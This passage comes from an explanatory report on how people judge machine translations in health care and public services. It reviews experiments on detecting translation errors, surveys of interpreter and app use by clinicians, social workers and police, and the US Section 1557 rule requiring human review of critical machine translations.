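Quality estimation raised its group's average score from 11.2 to 19.6, while the backtranslation group's average barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.6. Seeing the sentences a second time could explain some of the quality estimation group's gain, but the backtranslation group also saw them twice and ended significantly lower. Even 19.6 is a poor score. A physician who was completely certain every time would score about 20 by deciding correctly on 60% of the sentences, and tossing a coin would get 50% right.

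However, backtranslation helped more with the most dangerous translations. The table gives the share of physicians who decided correctly on the seven sentences for which Mehandru and colleagues list results.

| Content of the sentence | Risk from its translation | With backtranslation | With quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medication | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
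| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Explanation of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| No alcohol or driving with a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The quality-estimation labels explain much of this gap. Of the nine translations with at least a moderate risk, the software labeled two as consistent with the source, five as retaining most of the meaning, and only two as missing significant parts. The physicians seem to have followed the labels. The life-threatening translation had the lowest label, and 80% of the physicians decided correctly. The two high-risk translations had the middle label, and nearly half would have given the patient the faulty antibiotic instructions.

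Backtranslation, by contrast, seems to have made physicians more suspicious of translations in general. They did better than the other group on inadequate translations and worse on adequate ones. One backtranslation said that the patient would "lose consciousness after the vein injection", which is clumsy but close to the original, where the patient lost consciousness after getting an IV. A physician who knows no Chinese can't tell whether the clumsiness arose in the translation into Chinese or in the translation back, and may withhold a sentence that was fine.

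Which aid is better therefore depends on the stakes. Under confidence-weighted accuracy, needlessly withholding a harmless sentence counts as much as giving a patient a translation with a life-threatening error. A hospital that weighted mistakes by the harm they do might well prefer backtranslation for medication instructions, despite its lower overall score. It would also need to consider that some patients would have instructions only in English if a physician withheld the translation.

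The researchers told the physicians to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient, and to disregard lawsuits and regulations. Both conditions probably made the physicians more willing to use the translations. A patient who has heard the correct dose from an interpreter has some protection against a wrong dose in the written translation, and a physician who doesn't have to worry about lawsuits has less reason to reject it. The experiment is good evidence about which errors physicians can detect with each aid, but much weaker evidence about how often they would hand out a translation at work.

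### Four aids for sharing Spanish health advice

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, gave a similar decision to people in the United States who knew little or no Spanish. Participants imagined reading official COVID-19 guidance in English and wanting to pass it on to a Spanish-speaking neighbor. For each of 20 translations, they decided whether it was safe to share or needed a bilingual person to review it first. Half were safe, according to bilingual annotators, and nearly all the rest contained critical errors that the researchers had taken from a set of deliberately altered translations. The analysis covers 72 people, who judged each translation first alone and then with one of four aids:

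- *Error highlights* mark suspect words in the Spanish text, in colors that show how serious the error is.
- *Model explanations* are short assessments of the translation by Llama 3, a language model.
- *Backtranslation* shows the Spanish text put back into English by Google Translate.
- *Question-answer tables* list questions about the English original, such as who declared a pandemic. Llama 3 answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the backtranslation, and the table shows in color whether the answers match.

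| Aid | Correct decisions alone | Correct with aid | Safe translations, with aid | Unsafe translations, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Model explanations | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question-answer tables | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Accuracy rose by 11.3 percentage points with backtranslation, 10.6 with question-answer tables and 5.9 with model explanations. The 5.4-point gain from error highlights was not statistically significant. Highlights in a language that the user can't read show where a problem may be but not what it is, and participants found them the most mentally tiring aid.

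Model explanations more often led participants to change a correct decision to a wrong one, in 13.3% of cases compared with 7.2% for backtranslation and 7.8% for the tables. Participants still rated all three equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5, so a hospital that chose between them by asking staff which they liked would have missed this difference.

Without any aid, participants decided correctly on 73.3% of the safe translations and 50.9% of the unsafe ones. They sent about half of the unsafe translations for review but only about a quarter of the safe ones, so they must have noticed some signs of trouble. Spanish shares many words with English, so someone who doesn't speak it can sometimes spot a missing phrase or an altered word. An English speaker would find far fewer such clues in Chinese.

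In ordinary use, far fewer than half of translations would be unsafe. Suppose 8 in 100 are, as in the cost model's example. On these figures, unaided users would send about 29 of the 100 for review, though only 4 of those would need it, and would share the other 4 unsafe translations. Users with question-answer tables would send about 20 for review, including 5 or 6 of the unsafe ones, and would still share the other 2 or 3, roughly a third of the unsafe translations.

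Backtranslation did better here than in the two earlier experiments, probably in part because the tasks differed. Zouhar and colleagues asked people to produce a good translation, which is harder than rejecting a bad one. Mehandru and colleagues used Google Translate in both directions, so the software may have undone some of its own mistakes when translating back. Ki and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into correct Spanish, and there is no particular reason to expect Google Translate to reverse those. Question-answer tables depend on the same backtranslation, so they too may do worse on errors the software itself makes.

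### Museum visitors and errors of meaning

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, deliberately chose a task in which mistakes had almost no consequences. At Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find a lost item. They read four short Spanish messages with English translations, rated each translation, and chose which of two pictures matched the message. After each choice they learned whether they were right. Only the second and third translations contained errors.

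The type of error depended on the group. One group saw clumsy English that still pointed to the right picture, such as "bristle instrument" for a stringed instrument. A second group saw errors that changed the meaning but did not affect the choice of picture, and a third saw errors that changed the meaning and pointed to the wrong picture. In one of the third group's translations, *pantallas chicas* (small screens) became "girls in glasses", and the wrong picture showed a girl wearing glasses.

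Visitors who knew Spanish well gave lower ratings to translations with any of the three kinds of error, and the misleading translations did not make their choices less accurate. Those with some Spanish marked down the clumsy translations but not the changes of meaning. Those with no Spanish did not reliably mark down any of the errors, even the clumsy English that native speakers had spotted in earlier checks. Only 63 visitors knew no Spanish, and they were divided among three groups, so the study could easily have missed a modest ability to notice errors. But the misleading translations clearly led visitors with little or no Spanish to choose the wrong picture more often.

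Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who didn't know Spanish often relied on bad translations because they had no way to assess them, not because they believed them. Consistent with this, visitors who knew less Spanish rated themselves less confident in their choices. But everyone had to pick one of two pictures and nobody could decline or ask for help, so they had little alternative to relying on the translation. A traveler reading a sign often has no alternative either, but a nurse can sometimes call an interpreter.

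Visitors given misleading translations were more likely than others to report comparing the Spanish with the English, which suggests that losing points made them try harder. Those who knew little Spanish still chose badly, and the cost model implies that extra care helps little when *d* is near zero.

Being misled by an error did affect whether visitors wanted to use the tool again. On a five-point scale, average willingness was 2.90 in the group with misleading translations and 3.00 in the group whose mistranslations changed the meaning but did no harm. Two of the four mistranslations were the same in both groups, with only the pictures changed, so the consequences of the error probably explain at least part of this small gap. But willingness was lowest, at 2.81, in the group that saw clumsy but harmless English, so visitors were reacting to awkward wording at least as much as to being misled.

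The museum also told visitors immediately when they had chosen wrongly, whereas a nurse may never learn that a patient misread a translated dose. People can test a tool themselves, but only on things they can check. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026), for example, describes users of the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu testing its translation feature on codes and symbols whose meaning they already knew.

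### What people can do without detecting errors

None of these three experiments varied the stakes. The physicians all imagined a patient going home from an emergency department, the English speakers all imagined a neighbor in a pandemic, and the museum visitors all imagined a lost item. Comparing the studies doesn't isolate the effect of stakes, because the languages, participants and tasks also differed. The experiments show that being unable to detect errors makes it harder for people to adjust their reliance to the stakes, but they can't show that people fail to adjust it, since the same physicians might have been less cautious with a cafeteria menu.

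Someone who can't find the errors in a translation can still respond to the stakes by paying for a better one. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) built this choice into a game in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*. Forty-five people heard French passages and saw a machine translation of each sentence. They could accept each translation or give up points to replace it with a professional one. A computer program then used the finished passage to answer a question. A correct answer earned up to 12 points, minus the points given up for replacements, and a wrong one lost 6.

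Participants with only basic French did not get better at choosing which sentences to replace, and tended to replace more of them to avoid the penalty. The program answered 64% of their questions correctly, not far below the 70% for fluent speakers, but they averaged 38.5 points, compared with 57.0 for fluent speakers. Highlighting suspected errors raised accuracy from 65% with no aid to 70%, but it also lowered the average score from 46.9 to 38.5, because people often spent points replacing whatever the software had marked.

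Whether that was too cautious depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Over 16 questions, the highlights prevented slightly less than one wrong answer per person but lowered their scores by about 8 points overall. If a wrong answer had lost about 16 points instead of 6, and people had made the same choices, those with highlights would have scored about the same as those without them. These figures are rough because only 15 people used each type of aid.

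## When clinicians and public-service workers use an interpreter, an app or neither

The players in Han and colleagues' game could replace a doubtful translation at once, for a price they knew in advance. A clinician whose patient speaks little English can also call a professional interpreter, who is better than an app. The main drawback is the time this takes, which the clinician rarely knows beforehand. A relative, a bilingual receptionist, a phone app or slow English with gestures is usually quicker. The choices that clinicians, social workers and police officers make among these options are the most direct evidence on whether people seek better help when more is at stake.

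### What clinicians weigh

Molina, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *What Weighs into a Clinician's Decision to Request an Interpreter?*, studied this choice through a discrete choice experiment with 93 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at a large urban academic medical center. Participants responded to descriptions of encounters that differed in seven attributes, including the patient's English, the clinical complexity and whether a bilingual relative was present. Choosing between whole encounters shows which considerations matter more to clinicians, who could call them all important if they rated each one separately.

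A statistical model uses the clinicians' choices to estimate how much each attribute moves them toward requesting an interpreter. The usual measure of an attribute's importance is the gap in effect between its most and least persuasive levels, divided by the sum of these gaps for all seven attributes. If all seven had mattered equally, each would have accounted for about 14% of the decision. Whether the patient's English seemed good enough for the encounter accounted for 27.1%, clinical complexity for 19.4%, a bilingual relative's presence for 18.8%, and the other four attributes together for 34.7%.

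With these weights, a clinician would be less inclined to call an interpreter for a complicated case where the patient's English seemed adequate than for a simple case where it seemed poor, other things being equal. Adequate English and a bilingual relative in the room together weigh more than twice as much against calling as complexity weighs in favor of it. The exact weights depend on the encounters that the researchers described, since an attribute counts for less if its levels are close together. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody had to wait for an interpreter while other patients queued.

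Complexity is only a rough proxy for the stakes. A long discussion of several mild conditions is complex, but a misunderstanding may do little harm. Taking a tablet daily instead of weekly can be fatal with some drugs, even though the instruction is simple. Complexity also makes misunderstandings more likely, so a clinician who calls an interpreter for a complex case may be responding to a higher chance of error, greater potential harm or both.

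The 27.1% may also partly reflect the stakes. A patient's English may be good enough for a flu shot but not for a cancer diagnosis, and a clinician who judges it "for the encounter" may already be allowing for that. But clinicians can easily misjudge how much a patient understands. A British sexual health adviser described a patient who spoke good English but was confused about window periods, the time that must pass before a test can detect an infection. According to Karliner (2024), the most common way to establish a patient's English in the United States is to ask which language they prefer for medical care. Molina and colleagues recommend encouraging interpreter use whenever a patient names a language other than English, which would make the decision depend less on the clinician's impression.

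### How often clinicians go without an interpreter

Chen, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreter Use and Challenges in Primary Care*, surveyed a random sample of US primary care physicians and analyzed answers from 230 who had patients with limited English proficiency. This US legal term covers people who mainly use another language and have only a limited command of spoken or written English. About half the physicians (50.4%) said they always or often used a professional interpreter in person, by phone or by video. Slightly more (53.0%) regularly used ad hoc interpreters, meaning bilingual relatives, clinical staff or administrative staff, and some did both. The table shows how much the answers varied.

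| Physicians | Regularly use professional interpreters | Regularly use ad hoc interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| In private practice | 28.4% | 67.1% |
| In a large medical group or health maintenance organization | 67.6% | 44.9% |
| In an academic medical center | 63.6% | 36.4% |
| With up to 10 years in practice | 85.7% | 29.6% |
| With more than 30 years in practice | 29.5% | 60.9% |

A misunderstanding probably isn't much less serious for patients in private practice than for patients elsewhere, so the difference between settings more likely reflects how easily physicians can get an interpreter. Most of the physicians (78.3%) said logistical barriers, such as limited access or too little time, affected care at least sometimes. But the gap between newer and more experienced physicians remained after the researchers adjusted for practice setting and other characteristics. Physicians in the same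 kind of practice may wait about as long for an interpreter, so habit or training probably matters too.

These are self-reports from the 35.5% of eligible physicians who responded, and some may have overstated their use of professional interpreters. However, clinicians did admit to lapses in *Bridging Language Gaps in Health Care*, a survey by Ravi, Rodriguez and colleagues of 70 clinicians and staff at a family medicine clinic in Texas. In that survey, 51% of the clinicians said they had gone without a necessary interpreter at least once in the previous three months. They blamed long waits to connect, poor phone lines and patients who asked to use a relative or friend. The lapse was widespread, but the figure doesn't show how often it happened, since a single lapse was enough for a clinician to be counted.

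In *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments*, Li, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) combined studies from English-speaking emergency departments and estimated that staff used a professional interpreter in 29% of encounters where the patient needed interpretation. Departments differ so much that Li and colleagues would expect a new study to find a rate anywhere from 0% to 79%.

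Differences in the stakes could explain some of the variation. Staff used professional interpreters in 49% of encounters with children and 16% of those with adults, perhaps because they take more care when a child is ill. Li and colleagues also suggest that parents may push harder for an interpreter, or that hospitals may have stricter policies for children.

The stakes don't explain other differences as well. A few studies recorded interpreter use at each stage of a visit and generally found it higher when doctors and nurses first assessed the patient than at reassessment or at the end. In one, staff used a professional for 8 of 10 assessments by physicians, 12 of 66 reassessments and 5 of 11 conversations about discharge or admission. A quick check on someone's pain may not justify waiting for an interpreter, but more is at stake at discharge, because the patient is about to go home and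 follow the instructions alone. These counts are very small, but they suggest that staff may use interpreters more to find out what is wrong than to make sure the patient knows what to do about it.

A survey at Geneva's university hospitals, *Overcoming language barriers with foreign-language speaking patients*, shows a similar mismatch between departments. In psychiatry, 56% of respondents preferred professional interpreters to relatives or bilingual staff, compared with about 17% in the group covering anesthesiology, pharmacology and intensive care. Errors in intensive care can be fatal, but decisions there are urgent and some patients can't speak, whereas psychiatric care depends on conversation. The survey dates from 2009, before translation apps were common, so it covers only interpreting by people.

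Li and colleagues found no clear change in interpreter use across studies from 1997 to 2025. By contrast, TechTarget's *ACA rule boosted medical interpreter access, health equity* describes an analysis of nearly 6 million US survey responses in which the number of patients with limited English who got access to interpreters almost tripled between 2011 and 2023. Both findings may be right, because access could have improved in US health care generally while emergency staff, under more time pressure, used interpreters about as often as before.

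### Apps in consultations

Chen and colleagues asked physicians about human interpreters but not about apps. Clinicians also have reasons to keep quiet about using apps. Palmer reports in *Doctors Often Turn to Google Translate to Talk to Patients* that health systems and state medical registration boards discourage the use of Google Translate. Khoong told Palmer that clinicians use it "under the table". Many hospitals have no mechanism for translating written instructions, as Taira and colleagues point out, so emergency staff turn to the app by default.

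*Using Voice-to-Voice Machine Translation to Overcome Language Barriers in Clinical Communication* (Hudelson and Chappuis, 2024) reports what clinicians in Geneva thought of a translation app after trying it. In the trial, 14 health professionals used translation tools in 60 routine consultations. The main analysis covers 52 in which they spoke through Microsoft Translator. The professionals chose which consultations to include, but the researchers told them to avoid discussions of informed consent and any that might become emotional.

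| Professionals' view of the consultation | European languages | Non-European languages |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved their goals | 94.1% | 61.1% |
| Understood the patient sufficiently | 88.2% | 38.9% |
| Satisfied with the communication | 70.6% | 22.2% |
| Would use the app again with this patient if no interpreter were available | 85.3% | 44.4% |

The professionals did adjust to how well the app seemed to work. They were willing to use it again after fewer than half of the consultations in non-European languages, even when the alternative was no interpreter. They could notice some problems during the conversation, because a bad translation often produced a frown or a laugh and the speaker could rephrase. But a mistranslation that makes sense, such as a plausible but wrong dose, would not produce that reaction. Nobody systematically compared the translations with what each person had said,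 so the professionals may have thought they understood when they had not.

### What British workers use machine translation for

*Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* (Vieira, 2024) provides the fullest evidence on everyday use. In early 2024, 2,520 people who worked in health and social care, legal services, emergency services or the police completed an online questionnaire. Of these, 829 (33%) had used machine translation at work and described how. Because the participants came from a paid research panel, and about four in five worked in health or social care, the 33% is only a rough guide to the national rate.

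Of the 829 users, 40% had used machine translation at least once a month over the past year, and 96.1% had used Google Translate. Most (56.3%) had needed to speak with someone in person, 45.0% had needed to read or understand something, and 14.6% had used it to publish or distribute information. Most (78.3%) had used it for frontline tasks or public-facing information.

Earlier surveys that Vieira cites, including one of UK users by Vieira, O'Sullivan, Zhang and O'Hagan, found that people most often used machine translation simply to understand information. A private user who misreads a foreign web page usually bears the consequences personally, but when a nurse uses the same app to explain a treatment, the patient bears most of them.

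The workers' written answers show that some of them consider the stakes when deciding whether to use the app. They used it to tell patients when lunch was, or to rebook an appointment when an interpreter had not turned up. A trainee pharmacy technician advised colleagues to use it for greetings and simple questions, such as whether a patient was thirsty, but not for anything that could affect treatment. Others used it to take medical histories in emergency departments, explain doses, make arrests and discuss concerns about a child's safety. Twenty-one mentioned consent, although the questionnaire did not ask about it.

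These answers show that workers use apps in serious conversations, but not how often. To find out whether use falls as the stakes rise, researchers would also need to count the serious conversations for which the same workers called an interpreter. A conversation can also become serious after a worker has opened the app, for example when a patient mentions chest pain while confirming an appointment. One care coordinator used machine translation both to confirm appointments and to understand patients' medical complaints.

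About 82% of users agreed that machine translation had let them achieve their objective, and nearly nine in ten were at least somewhat confident that they could overcome language barriers with it. But 72.2% said that no workplace training had mentioned it, and few spoke Polish, the language they most often needed, so some of the successes they reported may have included mistranslations that nobody noticed. About half (53.1%) used other methods at the same time, most often a person who spoke the language, which may have caught some errors.

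Most of the workers (68.0%) had typically decided for themselves to use machine translation. Another 15.0% said their employer recommended it, even though National Health Service guidance for primary care advises against it. Vieira suspects that some of these workers were describing what their colleagues usually did. For most of the remaining workers, the other person had started using an app.

### Police searches and asylum

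Police officers also use translation apps to ask for consent. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), an officer in Kansas stopped a driver who spoke Spanish and little English. The officer used Google Translate to question the driver and ask for consent to a search, then found illegal drugs in the car. The judge excluded the evidence, ruling that the exchange did not show that the driver had understood the request. The officer had admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable, according to slides published by the Chartered Institute of Linguists. The slides list four other federal cases, from 2017 to 2023, in which defendants sought to exclude evidence after police had used Google Translate.

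In the Kansas case, the court excluded the prosecution's evidence because the translation was poor. That is unusual, and it happened only because the officer found something. If the car had contained nothing illegal, there would have been no evidence to exclude, and probably no court would have examined whether the driver had really agreed to the search. Court cases are therefore a poor guide to how often people consent to something they have not understood.

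In asylum and immigration work, the person who depends on the translation may have even less power to challenge it. One of 18 British social workers interviewed in late 2024 described using Google Translate at an airport to question a new arrival whose age was in doubt, because no interpreter was available. The person's age mattered because people under 18 receive support from social services, while adults may face removal from the country. The social worker used the app only to establish what the person was claiming, and the claim still had to be assessed. Staff also had to treat the person as a child unless they had evidence otherwise, which limited the harm a mistranslation could do at that stage.

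Interpreters are not always a reliable alternative. An official review of a baby's death in London in 2017 describes a key worker who tried to text the mother, a Vietnamese asylum seeker, using Google Translate. It went badly, and the worker's service decided to use an interpreter for all later visits. But on another occasion someone booked a Mandarin interpreter by mistake, and a doctor's practice asked the mother to bring a friend to interpret. The review concluded that language barriers could have made the mother more vulnerable and so put the child at risk.

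### Disregard for the stakes, or a lack of alternatives?

Workers go without interpreters they know they need, and they use apps for doses, arrests and consent. They may largely disregard the stakes, or they may be choosing sensibly when the alternative is a long wait or no communication at all. The cost model shows how far the wait could justify their choices.

Suppose calling an interpreter is free but each minute of waiting costs $3 in staff time. With the error rates in the earlier example, 8% for the tool and 1% for the human, a five-minute wait costs $15 and is worthwhile if an error would cost more than about $214. A 40-minute wait costs $120 and is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about $1,714. If waits are longer at night, a worker who calls an interpreter for a moderately serious conversation at noon and uses an app for the same conversation at midnight may be making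 the right choice both times.

The wait for an interpreter doesn't justify every decision to go without one. If an error would cost $10,000, waiting 40 minutes costs $120 and reduces the expected loss by $700, so the worker should wait unless the delay itself is dangerous. The wait also doesn't explain why some workers in the British survey used machine translation for written consent forms. A clinic can have a form translated before any patient arrives and use it for years, so the cost per patient is small.

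When no interpreter is available, the app should be compared with having no translation at all. Let *n* be the chance of a harmful misunderstanding without translation. The app is better than nothing whenever *p*, the chance with the app, is less than *n*, and its benefit, (*n* − *p*)*L*, grows with the potential loss *L*. If *n* is 30% and *p* is 8%, using the app reduces the expected loss by $22 when $100 is at risk and by $2,200 when $10,000 is. In such cases, following the common advice to avoid machine translation in serious situations would do more harm as the stakes rise.

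Some of the British examples fit this argument well. One social worker went with the police to arrest a parent for hitting a child, and finding a telephone interpreter took 30 to 40 minutes. In the meantime, the social worker used Google Translate to explain what was happening and ask whether a friend or relative could look after the child. A dementia support worker used Google Translate to calm distressed patients who might otherwise have needed physical restraint and sedation. Both workers had good reason to think that saying nothing would be worse than using the app.

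A flawed translation can also be worse than none. People who know they don't understand each other have a reason to keep looking for help, but an app can make them think they no longer need it. In an earlier British study, a mental health advocate described giving patients information translated with Google Translate and learning only later from an interpreter that the text was almost unintelligible. The app is also a poor substitute when doing nothing would be safer for the other person. The Kansas driver would have lost nothing if the officer, unable to ask for consent, had not searched the car.

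The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations. Differences between practice settings, and the reasons the Texas clinicians gave, suggest that workers would use interpreters more if access were easier. But access doesn't explain the habits of experienced physicians or the machine-translated consent forms. Workers seem to respond to the stakes, but so weakly that a delay, a helpful relative or a patient's apparently good English can outweigh them.

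One likely reason is that the patient or applicant bears most of the loss. A worker who gives that loss a tenth of its true weight would wait 40 minutes for an interpreter only if an error would cost more than about $17,100, rather than the $1,714 that would justify the wait at full weight. Legal duties and the threat of blame can make workers give the loss more weight. Several of the British social workers avoided apps for formal assessments, and some worried less about mistakes than about what a judge would think of Google Translate. This caution protects families when an interpreter is available, but it could deter a worker from using an app when there isn't one.

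Patients have the most to lose, but they wouldn't always choose an interpreter if the decision were theirs. In Chen and colleagues' survey, 77.8% of physicians said that patients' preferences, such as declining a professional interpreter or wanting a relative to interpret, affected care at least sometimes. In Geneva, 23 of 30 patients considered the app at least as good as an interpreter for discussing intimate matters. Privacy is a good reason to prefer an app, particularly in a small community where the interpreter may be a neighbor. But patients can't make an informed choice without knowing how often the app is wrong in their language, and the clinician offering it usually doesn't know either.

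## The US rule requiring human review of important translations

In American health care, federal rules limit clinicians' choice between an interpreter and an app. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (2010) bans discrimination on grounds including national origin, which can extend to a person's main language. Since 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulations under Section 1557 have specified when a person must review a machine translation. A nurse who would bear little of the loss from a mistake may see no reason to have a machine-translated consent form checked, but the regulations require the hospital to do so.

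### What the rule requires

The rule applies to health programs that receive any federal money, to HHS's own programs and to the insurance marketplaces that the Affordable Care Act created. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025) concludes that the rule covers virtually every organization in the health care system, from hospitals and doctors' offices to nursing homes and insurers. It reports that more than 25.6 million people in the United States have limited English proficiency. The rule doesn't apply to the police, so it would not have affected the traffic stop in Kansas.

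Covered organizations must take "reasonable steps" to give people with limited English proficiency meaningful access to their services. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires language help to be free, accurate and timely. Organizations must offer a qualified interpreter when a conversation needs interpreting, though the patient may decline, and must use a qualified translator when a document needs translating.

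HHS's civil rights office explained who counts as a qualified interpreter or translator in a December 2024 letter to health organizations, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*. A qualified interpreter must have demonstrated proficiency in both languages, interpret accurately and impartially without adding or omitting anything, and follow professional ethics, including confidentiality. A qualified translator must meet the same standards in writing. The definitions don't mention a diploma or certificate, but the office warns that an employee's own claim to speak a language well is not enough.

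About half of US primary care physicians regularly rely on bilingual relatives and staff to interpret, and the rule limits this too. In an emergency, an unqualified adult may interpret until a qualified interpreter arrives. Otherwise, they may interpret only if the patient asks for them in private, with a qualified interpreter present, and relying on them is appropriate in the circumstances. A child may interpret only in an emergency.

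The machine-translation clause, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), doesn't ban any tool. It requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

### Applying the conditions to four texts

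The clause doesn't list document types, so hospitals have to decide for themselves which documents meet its conditions. The table shows how a careful reader might apply those conditions to four common texts.

| Text | Critical to rights, benefits or access? | Accuracy essential? | Complex, non-literal or technical? | Review needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking notice | Usually not | Usually not | No | Usually not |
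| Appointment reminder | Arguably, if an error could cost the patient the visit | Yes for the date, time and place | Only if it includes medical preparation | Staff must judge |
| Medication list | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Surgical consent form | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The consent form and the medication list clearly require review. A consent form records a patient's decision about their own body, usually in technical language. A medication list may contain only short, plain sentences, but it still qualifies because a wrong dose can be dangerous and a text has to meet only one of the rule's conditions.

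The appointment reminder is harder to classify. Someone who comes on the wrong day may wait months for another appointment, which suggests that the text is critical to access. But if every date and time counted as critical, almost everything a clinic sends out would need review. There is a hint about what HHS considers important in another part of the rule, which requires organizations to attach a notice about free language help to certain documents. Youdelman and de Kervor's list of these documents includes consent forms, discharge papers, and communications that concern services and ask for a response. A reminder asking the patient to confirm could fall into the last group, although that list doesn't determine which translations need review.

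Adding a single detail to a message can mean that its translation needs human review. A reminder needs review if it tells a patient to stop eating at midnight or to skip a blood thinner before surgery, because accuracy is then essential. A parking notice may also need review if it explains how disabled patients can claim free parking, because it then concerns a benefit. For routine messages, a clinic can avoid deciding each time by having a translator approve a template once and changing only the date and time.

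Nguyen (2026) expects many health care documents to meet at least one of the rule's conditions for human review (*AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, an article for the law firm Sheppard Mullin). A cautious hospital might therefore send nearly everything for review, and the rule would then do little to separate serious texts from trivial ones.

In the cost model, the first two conditions are mainly about the loss from an error (*L*) and the third is mainly about the chance of one (*p*). The clause requires review when either is high, whatever the review costs. For example, technical instructions for joining the hospital's wireless network would need review even though a mistake would do little harm.

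The clause also treats all languages alike. In the Seattle study, machine translation made an impactful error in 24% of Spanish documents and 97% of Somali ones. If a review cost $40 and fixed 90% of the faulty documents, it would be worthwhile when an error would cause a loss of more than about $185 in Spanish or $46 in Somali. A rule that reflected these differences would match costs and risks more closely, but HHS would have to update it whenever the software changed. The current rule is also easier to apply, because a clerk can recognize a consent form more easily than estimate an error rate.

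### Live speech and emergencies

HHS reads the clause as covering spoken translation, although its references to "text", "documents" and "materials" might suggest otherwise. In the explanation it published with the regulation, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), HHS interprets its definition of machine translation as covering both speech and writing. Youdelman and de Kervor also read the clause this way, but Nguyen finds the regulations ambiguous about AI interpreting.

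The separate duty to offer a qualified interpreter may matter more in a consultation. The rule defines a qualified interpreter as a person who has demonstrated language skills and follows a code of ethics, so offering an app almost certainly doesn't satisfy that duty. A clinic that relies on an app for a planned consultation without offering an interpreter probably breaks the rule, even if the app makes no mistakes.

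A translator can't review live speech before the patient hears it. The December 2024 letter gives the example of an emergency medical technician who must treat someone urgently and has no other language help. The civil rights office accepts that machine translation may be reasonable while someone finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the output "as soon as practicable." The translator can do this only if the app or the technician keeps a record of the translation. An interpreter who arrives later could also go over the conversation again with the patient, as the rule requires after a relative has interpreted in an emergency.

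The office sets no deadline in hours, and a late review may prevent much less harm than a prompt one. If a patient takes a wrong dose on Tuesday and the translator finds the mistake on Wednesday, the correction can only prevent further wrong doses. In the cost model, a delay therefore lowers *d* even if the translator eventually finds every mistake.

For texts that don't need review, the letter advises organizations to warn patients that the translation may contain errors. The clause itself contains neither this warning nor the allowance for emergencies, and the letter includes a note that it doesn't bind the public. HHS had already recommended the warning and used the same emergency example when it published the regulation, although Nguyen presents the letter as a change from HHS's position earlier in 2024.

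### How the clause arose and where it stands

Some commenters on HHS's first Section 1557 regulation, in 2016, wanted it to ban machine translation, arguing that the software was inaccurate with medical vocabulary, especially in less common languages. HHS refused because a ban might "unintentionally stifle innovation", according to the translation-industry outlet Slator. In 2020, the first Trump administration replaced much of that regulation, promising in HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health and Health Education Programs or Activities* (2020) to remove "billions of dollars in undue regulatory burdens". That phrase referred to the whole regulation, so it is little evidence of what translation cost.

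The Biden administration proposed the current approach in 2022. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* describes a requirement for human review much like the one HHS adopted. Some commenters asked HHS to require review of every machine translation. Others wanted an exception for emergencies or objected that the proposal didn't allow for future innovation. HHS kept the conditions, arguing that they balance convenience against the importance of communication in health care. The regulation took effect on July 5, 2024, and the letter gave organizations until July 5, 2025, to fully implement the language provisions.

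The 2024 regulation also changed how HHS judges whether an organization has done enough. The 2020 version used a four-factor test, which weighed the importance of the service against factors such as the organization's resources. HHS must now give "substantial weight" to the importance of the service and of the particular communication to the patient. It may still consider other circumstances, such as a small rural clinic's difficulty finding an interpreter at midnight on a Saturday. This flexibility applies to the general duty to provide meaningful access, but the machine-translation clause requires a translator to review the output, with no exception for cost or distance.

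Since 2025, the Trump administration has withdrawn much of the other federal guidance on language access. Executive Order 14224, of March 1, 2025, made English the official language of the United States. The order applies to federal agencies and doesn't require them to stop producing documents in other languages. Youdelman and de Kervor conclude that it doesn't change hospitals' obligations to patients under civil rights law.

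The Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance for recipients of federal money on March 21, 2025, and cited the order in a later notice. The Attorney General issued a memorandum on July 14 that year. In the commentary *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025), the National Immigration Law Center argues that the underlying legal duties remain. The Treasury withdrew its guidance in August 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Dumps English Learner Protections*, and the Department of Homeland Security withdrew its guidance on July 14, 2026, according to AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026).

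The machine-translation clause has survived these changes and was still in the federal code on July 20, 2026. In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, on October 22, 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation to the extent that they treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which don't include the section on language access, and confirms that the rest of the regulation remains in force.

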